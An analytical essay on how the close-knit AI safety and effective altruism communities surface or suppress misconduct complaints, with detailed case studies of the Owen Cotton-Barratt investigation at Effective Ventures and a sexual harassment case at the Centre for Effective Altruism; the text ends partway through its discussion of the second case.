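# How close-knit AI safety communities surface or suppress misconduct

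## Misconduct, reporting and the AI safety community

AI safety is the field of research and policy work that tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. The field is small, and many of its members share employers, funders, offices, houses and friends. Someone who wants to report wrongdoing will often know the person accused and may well know the person who receives the complaint. Many members also believe that their work could affect whether humanity survives, and that they have little time left to do it. Churches, university departments and startups faced versions of this difficulty in handling complaints before the field existed.

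Interpersonal misconduct is harassment, abuse or coercion of one person by another. Institutional misconduct is wrongdoing in an organization's work or finances, such as fraud or hidden safety failures. Harassment often has no witnesses, so investigators have to weigh one account against another. Fraud tends to leave records that only a specialist can read. People who are harassed also usually know that something happened, unlike members of the public who rely on a doctored safety test.

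Both kinds of complaint go through the same channels, though, so they should be studied together. A junior researcher needs the same manager's reference whether the complaint is about that manager's behaviour at a party or the figures in a safety report. People making either kind of complaint also fear the same retaliation, from dismissal to the loss of references, funding or friends. Those who see a colleague suffer for one kind of complaint will probably hesitate to make the other, but this is a guess. An organization could easily audit its accounts well and handle harassment badly.

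### The steps a complaint must pass

A complaint can fail at many points, as an invented case shows. Mara is on a three-month research fellowship. Her mentor, Theo, keeps asking her out after she has refused, and has begun to hint that his reference depends on her answer.

1. Somebody has to recognise the event as wrong. Mara is new in town, and everyone she has met there mixes work with dating. She concludes that this is normal.
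2. She has to tell someone. Suppose Mara knows perfectly well that it is harassment. Her next application still needs Theo's reference, so she decides to wait until she has a job, and by then it seems too late.
3. The person she tells must be able to act. Mara confides in a housemate, who quietly warns two friends. This is a whisper network, private warnings between people who trust one another, and it may protect the two friends. Nobody in it has any authority over Theo.
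4. Someone has to establish the facts. Mara goes to the fellowship's intake desk, the person or team that first receives complaints. It consists of one operations manager, who goes climbing with Theo every Thursday. That is a conflict of interest: a tie of friendship, employment or money between the person handling a complaint and someone it concerns. The manager asks Theo, hears that it was a misunderstanding, and never reads the messages.
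5. A consequence has to follow. An outsider reads the messages and finds that Mara is right. But Theo's project is due in six weeks and nobody else can finish it, so the director asks him to be more careful.
6. Other people have to learn of it. The fellowship drops Theo and keeps the reason confidential. Another program down the corridor takes him on in the spring.

Surfacing means that a complaint reaches someone with the power and duty to act, and that person acts. It does not require a finding of guilt, so if Theo were innocent, a careful inquiry that cleared him would count. Suppression occurs when nobody makes the complaint, when it never reaches such a person, or when someone receives it and does nothing. It can happen without anyone intending it. Even the climbing partner and the director, who come closest to a cover-up, could sincerely deny it.

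If each of the six steps succeeded 80% of the time, independently of the others, only about a quarter of complaints would get through (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26). In practice, the steps affect one another. When nobody hears about a consequence, the next fellow in Mara's position has no reason to think reporting works, and so is less likely to report. But publicizing a case on weak evidence can ruin an innocent person, and the complainant may want confidentiality more than anyone.

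### Who belongs to the community

AI safety developed largely within two older movements, effective altruism and the rationalist community. Effective altruism is a philosophy and social movement that tries to use evidence and reason to work out how to do the most good. The rationalists are a looser group who try to reason more accurately, and they are strongest in the San Francisco Bay Area and on the website LessWrong. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky influenced them to take up the danger of AI early.

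A 2023 survey partly measures how much these movements still matter to careers. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, by a grantmaker at the field's largest funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), reports answers from 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. Asked for the four biggest influences on their careers, 25% listed a university group, 20% listed 80,000 Hours (a careers organization that came out of effective altruism), and 12% listed effective altruism conferences. Yudkowsky's writing came next at 11%. About 60% named at least one program that the grantmaker's team was funding. The funder ran the survey and found some respondents through such programs, which probably inflates the figures. The grantmaker also thinks that newcomers since 2023 more often come to AI safety directly.

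Not all effective altruism organizations work mainly on AI safety. GiveWell, a charity evaluator with close links to the movement, directs hundreds of millions of dollars a year to global health. Other effective altruists campaign against factory farming, and the Centre for Effective Altruism runs conferences for people interested in any of these causes. A mishandled complaint at one of these organizations is evidence about a network that many AI safety researchers pass through, but much weaker evidence about how a research lab behaves.

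In September 2025 AI safety organizations had the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time staff, up from about 400 in 2022. Roughly 600 were in technical research and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. These numbers are partly guesswork. They leave out many academics who do safety work without the label, and they include people who have little to do with the social scene, such as some 50 officials at the European AI Office. The close-knit part of the field is therefore smaller than the whole field, and nobody seems to have measured it. It is also taking in strangers quickly. Between 2,000 and 2,500 people will probably finish technical research fellowships in 2026 alone.

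Money is far more concentrated than people. The 2025 figures in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a regularly updated guide from a small funder, add up to about $566 million, with some double counting. Coefficient Giving accounts for $409 million of that, or 72%. Manifund expects newer funders to grow in 2026, which would reduce Coefficient Giving's share to a little over half. However, some funds share donors. Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient Giving's main funder, also supplied $29 million of the $63 million in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 main round. Jaan Tallinn supplied the rest, and both men fund a newer venture, Lightcone Commons.

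A grantee's funding can depend on one or two people. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) explains that, to move faster, the foundation now requires active sign-off on a typical grant from only one person besides the investigator. Lewars (2026), in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, argues that a single program officer's decision can all but settle whether a grantee survives, and recalls strategy meetings in which organizations asked what the foundation would think. Lewars says he has a conflict of interest because he runs a donor advisory and his own fund. An organization that depends on one funder has a strong motive to keep a scandal quiet, but a funder with that much influence could, if somebody told it, force a change that no professional body in the field could.

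People from different AI safety organizations work and meet in the same few places. Constellation, a shared workspace in Berkeley funded by Coefficient Giving, hosts over 200 people a week from dozens of AI safety organizations, according to its recruitment notice, *Expression of Interest*. Mox describes itself as San Francisco's largest AI safety coworking space and the city's main effective altruism community space. It had 183 members in early 2026, held 377 events in its first year or so, and gives guest access to staff from 19 partner organizations. One member compared it to a second home.

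Fellowships do something similar for newcomers. The research fellowship MATS (2026) offered its autumn fellows $5,000 a month, housing, meals, travel and mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, so a fellow may rely on one program for housing, income and an introduction to the profession. Places are scarce. MATS had about 2,200 applicants for its summer 2026 cohort, and its *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026) puts a cohort at about 120 fellows and 100 mentors. Fellows tend to meet again. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Clay reviewed 647 public profiles of people from nine fellowships and found that 139 had done at least one more. About 80% still worked in AI safety, a figure Clay calls directional.

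Friendship and hiring also overlap. In one career story from *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, a researcher made most of his close friends in a student AI safety group and thinks a conversation at its retreat probably got him his job. In another, someone interning at a research lab got to know a grantmaker who later offered him a job at the foundation that funds the lab. Neither story involves anything improper, but they show how hard it would be to find someone with no stake in a dispute.

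### Three conditions that could cut either way

People tend first to blame or credit dense ties, meaning a network in which most people know one another and share several kinds of relationship, such as work, funding, housing and friendship. On the hopeful view, warnings spread fast in such a network and a bad reputation follows a person from job to job, which ought to deter misconduct and make reports easier to check. On the other view, there is no neutral listener, and a complainant stands to lose everything at once. That risk depends heavily on the complainant's outside option, which is the job, funding or social life they could have after leaving. *Silicon Valley's Rabbit Hole Problem*, an essay by women who describe sexual assaults in the Bay Area's technology scene, argues that victims leave their careers and friends less because of the assault itself than because of the loss of belonging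 that follows when they speak. The essay is testimony from women who write as injured parties, not a measurement.

If reputation matters more than the lack of a neutral listener, complaints in dense networks should reach someone with authority sooner than elsewhere. If the lack of a neutral listener matters more, then in the typical case many people will have known for years without anyone in authority acting. Newcomers are a useful test because a warning that circulates among old friends may never reach a newly arrived fellow.

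The concern about charismatic founders is that their authority may distort other people's judgement. An admired founder can set a high standard by example and dismiss an offender in an afternoon, where a committee might take months, but the same admiration can make people unwilling to challenge the founder. For *The Real Life Consequences of Silicon Valley's AI Obsession*, a Bloomberg report, Huet (2023) interviewed Larissa Hesketh-Rowe, a former chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism. She said that when high-status members called AI risk vital, others deferred, and that anyone who failed to see it felt not smart enough. She was talking about research priorities, so it is an inference that followers who distrust their own judgement about research could easily distrust it about a founder's conduct too. Comparing how an organisation handles complaints about ordinary staff with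 how it handles complaints about the founder or the founder's favourites would help test this, since high standards should show up in both.

Mission urgency is the belief that the group's work is so important, and time so short, that other concerns should give way. It is common near the top of the field. In a February 2026 survey of people due to attend a summit on existential risk, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25% among the 59 who agreed to share their answers publicly. The organizers had invited people who already took the danger seriously, so the figure does not represent AI researchers in general. Someone who holds such a view has an unusually good reason to report a falsified safety test, since that test might be the only safeguard against a disaster. The same person also has a reason to overlook bad behaviour by a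 colleague whose research seems irreplaceable. Urgency could therefore make people more likely to report institutional misconduct but less likely to report interpersonal misconduct.

In Huet's report, a woman who had moved to the Bay Area to work in AI said that she heard stories of sexual misconduct by male leaders, and that when she asked about them, her peers dismissed them as minor flaws compared with the threat of an AI apocalypse. She later alleged that an AI researcher she had dated committed sexual misconduct against her, and she filed a police report. She said that people questioned her mental health to discredit her, and she eventually moved to Canada. She asked Huet not to name the man because she feared retaliation, so readers cannot compare his account with hers.

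Other people Huet interviewed described the same reasoning. Rochelle Shen, who used to run a group house on the edge of the rationalist scene, recalled a mediator in a misconduct case telling her "You don't want to ruin his career" and asking her to think of the consequences for the community. A document from the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a rationalist training organization, is firmer evidence than these recollections. In 2018 two people accused a man who volunteered and worked for CFAR of abusing them during relationships with him. A CFAR committee responded by circulating a summary of its inquiry into earlier claims, which largely cleared him and described him as "aligned with CFAR's goals and strategy". The committee thus included his usefulness to the mission in a written finding about his conduct. After an outcry, CFAR called its response "terribly inadequate", disbanded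 the committee and banned him from its events. He did not respond to Huet's requests for comment.

Some effective altruists objected to the article, saying that several cases were years old, that most concerned rationalists rather than effective altruists, and that organizations had already expelled some of the accused. Others replied that few victims of sexual assault go to any authority and fewer still to a journalist, so the eight women Huet interviewed could represent many more. Neither side had a rate to compare with other professions. Complainants were wary of the press too. Lucretia, a pseudonymous AI researcher who had spoken to TIME for its 2023 report on sexual harassment in effective altruism, later published her own account to tell it "without media distortions". Huet's interviews are also limited as evidence about urgency, since a journalist looking for women whom the community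 had failed would be unlikely to find a complaint that someone took seriously because the mission mattered to them.

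## A complaint handled by a friend: Effective Ventures, 2021–2024

One account in TIME's 2023 report concerned a man whom a complainant had reported two years earlier to the people whose job was to hear such complaints. They did what she asked, and she thanked them. He stayed on the board of the charity that housed them, and its trustees later found that he had behaved similarly again after a warning.

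### The team and whom it answered to

The Community Health team at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) is the closest thing effective altruism has to a central place to take complaints. It started in 2015, according to CEA's *Contact people for the EA community*, and hears about anything from harassment to dishonesty. According to the team's update *Community Health & Special Projects* (2023), caseworkers listen to people who have had a bad experience and talk to those who caused it about behaving better. They can bar someone from CEA's events and warn other groups and organizations. The same small staff also advises on mental health problems, projects that involve minors and politically sensitive work.

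The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the team is separate from CEA's human resources staff. A later harassment case arose among CEA's own employees. A ban from CEA's conferences can hurt someone who looks for jobs and funding there. But the team cannot dismiss a researcher from a university or make anybody hand over messages, and a warning to another organization works only if that organization listens.

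Julia Wise was the team's community liaison in 2021, and Nicole Ross became her manager that year. CEA's executive director ranked above both of them. CEA was one of several projects inside Effective Ventures, an umbrella organization made up of a British charity (EV UK) and an American one (EV US). The trustees of those charities had final authority.

Owen Cotton-Barratt joined the EV UK board in March 2020. He was a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), where he had set up a programme for junior researchers. He had also advised CEA's chief executive part-time from 2017 and helped choose a new director in 2019. Chana Messinger, the team's interim head, pieced this history together in a comment on the *EV UK board statement on Owen’s resignation* by Zabel, Beckstead and colleagues (2023). Another commenter had the impression that the umbrella organization rarely interfered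 with its projects before late 2022, so the board's authority over Wise may have mattered less than the formal structure suggests, though Cotton-Barratt had been near the top of her organization for years.

### The complaint of 2021

In 2021, a woman told Wise that she had found many aspects of her dealings with Cotton-Barratt several years earlier inappropriate. Wise was a friend of his and told the woman so. The friends lived in different countries and were not close, but their families had spent time together. According to Wise's account, published with the statement by Zabel and colleagues, Wise and the woman went ahead because they couldn't think of a better option, although the woman thought it unhealthy that people with power were so entwined.

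They then discussed what the woman wanted done. Wise spoke to Cotton-Barratt about his behaviour and the power he held, and he apologized to the woman. Wise alerted several of his colleagues so they could step in if they saw something similar. The researchers Cotton-Barratt mentored received an email encouraging them to bring any concerns to Wise. The woman wrote back that she felt relieved and appreciated the help.

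One of the colleagues Wise alerted was Toby Ord, who worked at FHI and was also an EV UK trustee. They discussed reducing the risk at FHI, and Wise does not remember whether the board came up. She also told Ross there were concerns, but gave her few details. Ord therefore knew part of the story as a colleague, but the board as a whole did not know about it.

Wise had already heard about an earlier situation from a third party. She asked the woman involved whether she had concerns but got no reply. After the 2021 complaint, she asked another woman on a hunch and learned of a further case. Around late 2022, Cotton-Barratt himself told Wise that he had made someone else uncomfortable. Wise did not contact that woman. None of these cases seemed as serious to her as the 2021 complaint, and one of the women said he had apologized and things were "totally fine". Wise later wrote that the cases formed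 a pattern she should have taken more seriously.

### TIME's report and the resignation

On 3 February 2023, *Effective Altruism Promises to Do Good Better* (Alter, 2023) reported that seven women connected to effective altruism had told TIME of harassment, coercion or sexual assault. One described an unnamed "influential figure" who arranged for her to fly to Britain for a job interview. She said she was surprised to find she was expected to stay in his home, and that he made an explicit sexual remark to her when she arrived.

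Wise replied for the Community Health team. She said that TIME had given the team no chance to explain what it had done. By her account, the team had acted on some of the incidents years earlier, had offered help in others and heard nothing back, and had not known about the rest. Critics also objected to a line from one of her earlier posts about giving people "a second or third chance". Wise explained that she had meant cases such as inappropriate comments, not assault. That policy is defensible for minor misconduct, but only if somebody keeps track of how many chances each person has had.

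The unnamed figure was Cotton-Barratt. Zabel and colleagues report that after the article appeared, he and Wise agreed that she would decide whether others at Effective Ventures should learn his identity. She decided that they should and told both boards on 3 February. Her decision was right, but the accused man and his friend should not have chosen who would make it.

He resigned on 11 February. He also gave up his role at Wytham Abbey, a conference venue, and stopped helping to organize a summit on existential security. When a reader asked whether anyone would have investigated him without the article, Wise said she hoped she would eventually have seen that there was more to do, "but it's possible I wouldn't have recognized this".

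Cotton-Barratt published an apology later that month. He wrote that he had thought of the woman as a friend with whom he was experimenting with unusual frankness. He said he had suggested her for the job but did not work for the organization and had no part in its decision, and that his role in connecting people with positions came later. He accepted that he had held a good deal of power over her without noticing, and that she had felt pressure to match his tone. He also said that on four other occasions he had expressed attraction to someone in a way he now regretted. He stopped taking on new mentees, recommending grants and organizing events, and planned to decide with his therapist when to resume. Some members replied that somebody else should make that decision, since he was apologizing for poor judgement.

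### What the investigation found

The two boards commissioned the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills to examine both Cotton-Barratt's conduct and the team's response. Its investigators interviewed him, Wise, Ross, Ord and several women, and read messages from the time. They approached women Wise already knew had had relevant dealings with him, so the inquiry could easily have missed anyone she didn't know about. Only the boards and their lawyers saw the full report. Ross, by then a trustee of EV US, took no part in the boards' deliberations.

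The boards gave their conclusions in January 2024, in Effective Ventures' *EV investigation into Owen and Community Health*. They found that he had repeatedly expressed sexual or romantic interest in women who were younger and less influential than he was, and that several of them were upset by how often he did it or by what he said. Some could not easily avoid him at the time, including one who was staying at his house. He had not consistently acknowledged conflicts of interest, and in at least one case he had kept trying to make contact after being asked to stop. Before some of the later instances, Wise had told him that his behaviour was inappropriate. The boards called this sexual misconduct and said it had caused substantial harm, which he should have at least partly foreseen.

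The boards banned him for two years from jobs, volunteering, events, retreats and coworking membership at Effective Ventures and its projects. The ban was counted from his resignation, so nearly half of it had already passed. He could still post on the movement's online forum and visit a coworking space for a particular meeting. Before returning to any activity, he had to complete training on sexual misconduct, and after the ban he would need the boards' permission to attend overnight events or join a coworking space. During the ban, the boards could also veto any grant to him. But Effective Ventures was already splitting into independent organizations, each of which could set its own terms.

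The boards also found that the Community Health team had made important but unintentional mistakes. It had handled only some of the reports about him reasonably. They found no clear evidence that friendship had biased Wise's response, but the team had no formal way to pass the case to someone else and no policy on when to tell the boards. Few people checked her decisions, and the team had not tried hard enough to get more information from at least one of the women. The boards considered suspending or firing staff but instead ordered written policies on conflicts and escalation, subject to approval by the two charities' lawyers.

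Cotton-Barratt accepted the restrictions and called the overall impression "broadly accurate", but disputed some particulars. He was confused by the finding that he had ignored a request to stop contact, and thought it might be a garbled version of something he had told the investigators. He said that in the case he knew of, he had regarded the matter as a settled "no" and had not realized that the woman would read some of what he said as continued interest. A supporter claimed that Cotton-Barratt had written evidence against the finding. Cotton-Barratt did not fully agree with that description, and said he could not show the boards his evidence without exposing the woman's identity. He first doubted that more than one woman had complained about frequency, then conceded that it was plausible. In response to Effective Ventures, he wrote that he believed he had "always followed the letter of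 policy" on recusal for conflicts of interest.

Outsiders cannot settle these disputes because the confidentiality that protected the women also hid the evidence. The boards told readers to give their own findings less weight for that reason.

### Was two years too long?

Members argued about the ban in the comments on the findings. Jonas Vollmer, who had worked with Cotton-Barratt and advised him on writing publicly about the case, supported a temporary ban but thought two years was a long time. He attributed Cotton-Barratt's behaviour to a poor understanding of other people's feelings, blindness to his own power and obsessive worry about being a bad person, and thought it was unlikely to happen again. A woman writing under a pseudonym said she had met Cotton-Barratt in her late teens and he had made her feel safer in the community, once by helping her out of a manipulative situation. She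 thought excluding him would probably do more harm than good. Another commenter saw nothing unethical in expressing interest in someone despite a difference in power, and suspected Effective Ventures of making an example of him after bad publicity.

Others answered that the boards had found much more than a few declined invitations, and that many organizations would cut ties with a trustee over the TIME account alone. One pointed out that people he had treated well would praise him whether he had reformed or was merely good at charming colleagues. Someone who had worked closely with him wrote that he had favourites and treated others, including the writer, very poorly. He replied that he was sorry and invited them to tell him more. A member who had supported victims in other cases worried that the praise would discourage complaints. Everyone knew what he had contributed to the community,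 but the women were anonymous, so nobody could praise them.

The most useful evidence on how long the ban should be is that he behaved in similar ways after Wise had spoken to him. This shows that a private talk was not enough, and his friends' confidence in his character does not address that. It shows less about how he would behave after public exposure and therapy. A two-year ban, half of it already served, seems moderate on those facts. The ban did not end his career. Forethought's profile page, *Owen Cotton-Barratt*, describes him as a research consultant and lists several articles on AI from 2026.

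The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, also looked at the case. It had opened an inquiry into EV UK in December 2022 over the charity's links to FTX, a bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange. The trustees reported the Cotton-Barratt matter to the Commission the day after he resigned. The Commission's *Charity Inquiry* (2024), published that May, says the trustees' own investigation found an "isolated serious incident" and no systematic or wider issues of a similar kind in the charity. The trustees had revised their safeguarding policies, and the Commission advised them to go further.

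"Isolated" is hard to reconcile with the boards' own findings about several women on several occasions. Perhaps the Commission meant that only one man was involved. As far as its account shows, it did not reach that view independently by interviewing complainants, so the word adds little to what the trustees had already concluded. The Commission's findings on conflicts of interest are more informative. Wise was working in an organization that had barely thought about such conflicts. Until October 2022, EV UK did not require new trustees to disclose potential conflicts, and it gave neither trustees nor staff formal training in recognizing them.

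### What each woman could not see

The woman who complained in 2021 knew about her own case, while Wise eventually knew about four. A complainant will naturally ask for a remedy that fits what happened to her. If four women each have an experience that is bad but not terrible, and a caseworker does what each one asks, the result may be four apologies, without anyone having considered whether the man should be mentoring junior researchers or sitting on a board.

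In this case the complainant never asked Wise to keep the matter from the board, so her wishes were not the obstacle. They do not seem to have discussed the possibility. They talked about which of the trustee's colleagues and mentees should know, and the people they chose seem to have become the only ones to be told. It was for the charity to decide whether he should remain a trustee, and the complainant could not reasonably have been expected to raise that question.

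Wise also could not have settled the matter by asking the other women whether they were all right. In a draft of his apology, Cotton-Barratt wrote that he and the woman in the TIME account had discussed feelings of mutual attraction. He believed they had both said so explicitly, but when he checked the draft with her, he learned that this had not been her experience. If she could not be candid with him, another junior woman might find it hard to be candid with Wise, who was his friend. The woman who said things were "totally fine" may have meant it, but Wise had no good way to tell.

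Acting on a pattern regardless of what complainants want would give people a reason to stay quiet, because they would lose control of a complaint by making it. In the discussion after the resignation, one woman wrote that Wise's response in 2021 was what she would want if she were ever a victim. She said she would now be afraid to report, because people might feel obliged to react very strongly. Another said there was no way she would take anything to the team any more. These two comments may not represent wider opinion.

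A caseworker can respect a complainant's wishes about her name and story and still let a colleague review the full list of cases. The team has sometimes done this by removing names before asking for advice. This works less well in a small community, where the details that make a case serious often identify the people involved. In her comment on Effective Ventures' findings, Wise said she wished she had asked the women's permission to consult a colleague or hand the case over, and some would probably have agreed.

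She also said there that she should have asked the woman in the last case for her side, which would have revealed conduct that Wise learned of only after the investigation. She said she should have told Cotton-Barratt specifically what to change, and raised her concerns with CEA and Effective Ventures earlier and more clearly. Ross apologized for not getting more details, and thought that doing so would probably have led to different actions and prevented some harm.

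### Handing the case over

The team changed its practices after an internal review that included advice from seven outside professionals in fields such as law and human resources. Most cases now go to more than one person. Caseworkers seek further information more readily, give blunter feedback, receive automatic reminders to follow up old cases, and meet monthly to check that they are doing all this. A new system would flag complaints about the same person that reach different caseworkers. It could help in other cases, but it would have made no difference in this one because Wise already had all the information herself.

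The lower threshold for declaring a personal conflict is the change most relevant to this case. Messinger wrote that if such a conflict came up again, the team "would have it owned by someone else". Under that rule, the complainant would not have had to decide in 2021 whether to accept a friend of the accused as her caseworker. She could see no other source of help at the time, so her consent did little to resolve the conflict.

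It is less clear who would have taken over. Messinger dates much of the improvement in double-checking cases to late 2021, when Catherine Low joined, and Wise says handing cases over became more practical as the team grew. A new caseworker might also have taken the same first steps, since the boards found no clear evidence of bias. I expect the difference would have come later, when Cotton-Barratt reported the last case himself. Someone who did not know him socially would have had less reason to rely on his version and more reason to ask why a man with this record was a trustee.

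Passing the case to a colleague would also have left the other conflict in place, because everyone on the team worked for an organization that Cotton-Barratt helped to govern. As of January 2024, Messinger planned to ask an outsider for an independent view of complaints about the leadership of Effective Ventures, though she was not sure that a suitable person would always be willing. This arrangement would not amount to third-party oversight if the team could choose the adviser and disregard the advice. The team had considered leaving CEA or Effective Ventures, which it thought might give it useful independence but make some coordination harder.

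According to the Centre for Effective Altruism's 2023 update, the team was also considering whether to investigate concerns about people in AI safety more widely. Messinger acknowledged that it would have less power to act there, for example by turning someone away from an event. She hoped the team's experience and the field's overlap with effective altruism would persuade some people in AI safety to listen.

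## A harassment case among fifty colleagues: the Centre for Effective Altruism, 2024–2026

In the Cotton-Barratt case, one caseworker knew most of the story and the trustees as a body knew none of it. In a later case at CEA, the chief executive had the evidence almost from the start. Frances Lorenz, who worked on the team that runs CEA's conferences, describes the case as the injured party in *CEA's response to sexual harassment* (Lorenz, 2026). She says CEA had already revised its anti-harassment policy after Effective Ventures dealt with Cotton-Barratt. Zachary Robinson, the chief executive, replied publicly four days after she published. He apologized and added some context, but did not dispute her main facts.

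### The document and its readers

In the summer of 2024 Lorenz survived a sexual assault unrelated to CEA. That November a colleague, whom she calls Riley, sent a long document of complaints to five people: Robinson, someone in human resources (HR), Riley's manager and two other colleagues. By her account it described the assault, speculated about her mental health and commented on her partner and friends. It also recalled the two times Riley had asked her out. HR later gave it to the new chief operating officer, and CEA's in-house lawyers received it too. By the end of the case at least 11 people had had access to it, in an organization of about 50.

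Riley does not seem to have told his side in public. CEA's lawyers told Lorenz that Riley said he had been trying to decide whether to stay at CEA. They also said the document was not only about her. Robinson wrote that the complaints concerned "a colleague's behavior" without saying whose. Lorenz and Riley worked on different teams and shared no projects. According to her partner, nobody at CEA told Lorenz of any concern about her in the nine months that followed.

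A few months after Riley sent the document, one recipient told Lorenz about it and read parts of it aloud. The recipient would not hand over a copy and kept asking Lorenz not to tell HR. Lorenz was already coping with post-traumatic stress and a police investigation, and she no longer trusted HR. CEA opened an investigation only after she complained to its lawyers in August 2025.

Robinson apologized for leaving Lorenz to speak up for herself. But Lorenz would probably never have known there was anything to speak up about if the recipient had not broken confidence. She had not learned of it through CEA's formal channels. The recipient was worried enough to warn her privately, despite expecting to get into trouble, but as far as anyone has said did not raise the concern with management.

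### Why the readers did nothing

One commenter on *CEA's response to sexual harassment* doubted that HR, the lawyers, Robinson, the chief operating officer and several managers could all have independently failed a basic moral test. The commenter thought it more likely that the document had read like a messy complaint with too much personal detail, and nobody in the discussion had seen it. Robinson had, though, and called its content "inappropriate and excessive". Two reviews also went against Riley.

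The rest of the objection assumes that the five readers decided independently. If each had an even chance of raising the alarm and decided separately, all five would stay silent only about 3% of the time (0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03). But these readers almost certainly did not decide separately. HR had received a complaint and was reading to judge whether it was justified, so the passages about Lorenz could look like background. The chief operating officer got the document from HR and could assume HR was already handling it, as could Robinson. HR, in turn, could be reassured that the chief executive had read it and not objected. Riley's manager had a duty to hear Riley out.

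This is a reconstruction, since none of them has explained their thinking in any detail. It fits the findings of the second investigator, who saw no evidence that managers had believed they were looking at sexual harassment and ignored it. Lorenz accepts this and blames negligence and ignorance.

Failing to notice the passages was also convenient. Another commenter wrote that a reader in HR who took them seriously would have had to discipline someone they knew, would probably have heard from Riley that this was retaliation for his complaint, and would have had an excruciating conversation with Lorenz. Doing nothing would cause the reader no trouble unless she found out. The temptation to do nothing must have been stronger in an office where they would all keep meeting at lunch than in a large company.

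CEA told the second investigator that its staff valued very candid conversations with their managers. He did not accept this as mitigation, and found it hard to understand why no manager had seen that the information was highly personal, even if they missed the harassment. Lorenz adds that her own team was just as open and never produced anything like it. Someone else in the discussion suspected that effective altruism teaches people to discount moral reactions they cannot defend with arguments, so a reader might feel uneasy but not object. That is possible, but the commenter was openly speculating. Neither Lorenz nor Robinson describes anyone excusing Riley because his work was important, so mission urgency probably explains little here.

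CEA's policy, as Lorenz quotes it, required managers who observed suspected harassment to take appropriate steps or face discipline. A manager who never suspects harassment has no reason to think this rule applies. Lorenz doubts that policy was the problem at all, because Riley had sent the evidence to the people who were supposed to receive reports. She is right that they needed no new rule for handling harassment once they had spotted it. But they had failed to spot it, and a blunter rule might have helped with that, such as one requiring HR to remove any account of a colleague's health or sex life before passing a complaint on.

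### A confidential complaint

Robinson explained that an employer has to treat complaints confidentially, take them seriously and protect the people who make them from retaliation, or staff become afraid to raise concerns. He said CEA had concentrated on Riley's complaints and been "too focused on following a standard HR process", so several people missed what else the document contained. He said CEA should have investigated without waiting for Lorenz to act.

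Lorenz replied the same day, saying that a document sent to five people at the outset was "a circulated internal document", not a confidential HR complaint. A commenter pointed out that, by Lorenz's own account, Riley had done most of the inappropriate sharing, while HR had passed the document only to the chief operating officer and the lawyers. Lorenz agreed that HR still owed Riley confidentiality, but said it could have handled his complaint separately from what he had written about her. She said HR could have told him to stop sharing the document and to rewrite his complaint without other people's personal information, and then assessed the complaint on its merits.

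That answer seems right. Confidentiality made it awkward to tell Lorenz about the document, because that would have revealed that Riley had complained about somebody. But it gave HR no reason to hand the passages about Lorenz to the document's next reader. The fear of deterring complaints also applies to people in her position. After her post appeared, one reader wrote that they knew of similar and worse incidents elsewhere in effective altruism, AI safety and the rationalist community. They had planned to report them to CEA but no longer would.

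Lorenz had gone to the Community Health team before she made her formal complaint. Her partner says the team arranged for her and Riley to work in separate rooms. CEA then told the team to stay out of an HR matter, and HR said it would handle things. An employer has legal duties to its staff that a community caseworker cannot carry out, and two teams questioning the same people could easily leak information or make conflicting promises, so there is a case for leaving such matters to HR. Here, though, doing so excluded the people at CEA with the most practice in recognizing harassment, and left the matter with staff who had already had the document for months. The team could hardly insist on staying involved, since its members worked for Robinson too.

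### The two reviews

Lorenz's account of the two reviews is the only detailed one in public.

| | First review, August–October 2025 | Appeal to the board, finished by February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who ran it | CEA's lawyers did the interviews, and outside counsel made the decision | An outside investigator whom the board appointed |
| Legal test | Harassment | Sexual harassment under the Equality Act 2010 |
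| What Lorenz could see | Nothing of the document before the decision | Never the document itself, only a summary by CEA's lawyers, though she had the investigator's findings |
| Finding | Riley's conduct was harassment | It was sexual harassment, and CEA had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it |
| What followed | A no-contact order, training for managers and new policies. Riley stayed and Lorenz resigned | Riley left. Robinson apologized and CEA reached a settlement with her |

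The choice of test mattered because British law treats harassment related to a characteristic such as sex or disability separately from unwanted conduct of a sexual nature. Either can be unlawful because of its effect on the victim's dignity or working environment, if it is reasonable for the conduct to have that effect, so Riley's intentions, which Lorenz felt CEA's lawyers dwelt on, could not clear him by themselves. But the employer's duty under the Worker Protection Act 2023 to take reasonable steps covers only sexual harassment. A review that considered only harassment related to a characteristic could therefore find against Riley without examining whether CEA had met that duty.

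CEA's lawyers said they had used the harassment test because Lorenz never specifically asked for the other one. They also said they had skipped a formal grievance hearing so that she would not feel she had to run the process herself. These explanations are hard to reconcile, because under the first, she needed to know which legal test to request.

The first review did not examine the managers who had read the document and done nothing, even though they could be disciplined for this under the policy. Lorenz was told that CEA wanted to finish quickly for her benefit, and that investigating the managers would have caused delay. The review did finish quickly and found in her favour. But nobody asked Lorenz whether she would rather wait, and CEA's lawyers had a conflict of interest because they worked for the managers whose inaction was at issue. Bringing in outside counsel did not remove the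 conflict, because the counsel relied on interviews conducted by the in-house lawyers.

Lorenz and Riley shared an office, and CEA suggested measures such as "designated walking paths" and "assigned meal times" to keep them apart. It would not bar Riley, even temporarily, from staff retreats or from the conferences Lorenz was responsible for organizing, where his attendance was optional. CEA offered to pay for Lorenz to see a doctor. It also said it was taking other steps it could not disclose, so its response to Riley may have been firmer than she could tell. Lorenz resigned and then appealed.

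Similar objections arise outside effective altruism. *Sexual harassment at work* (Freyd, 2026) reports on interviews with 30 American workers who had experienced sexual harassment, most of them in service jobs around San Francisco. They favoured an independent body to report to, verbal support, and action to protect the victim. The sample is small and comes from very different workplaces. Still, CEA's first review fell short on all three, except that the director of Lorenz's team, who had pushed for an outside review, supported her.

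### Whether the plan to publish made the difference

In an informal call during the appeal, a board member raised the idea of a settlement. Lorenz told him that she intended to write about her experience and would not sign anything that prevented her from doing so. The investigator delivered his report a few weeks later, and Robinson contacted her the same day.

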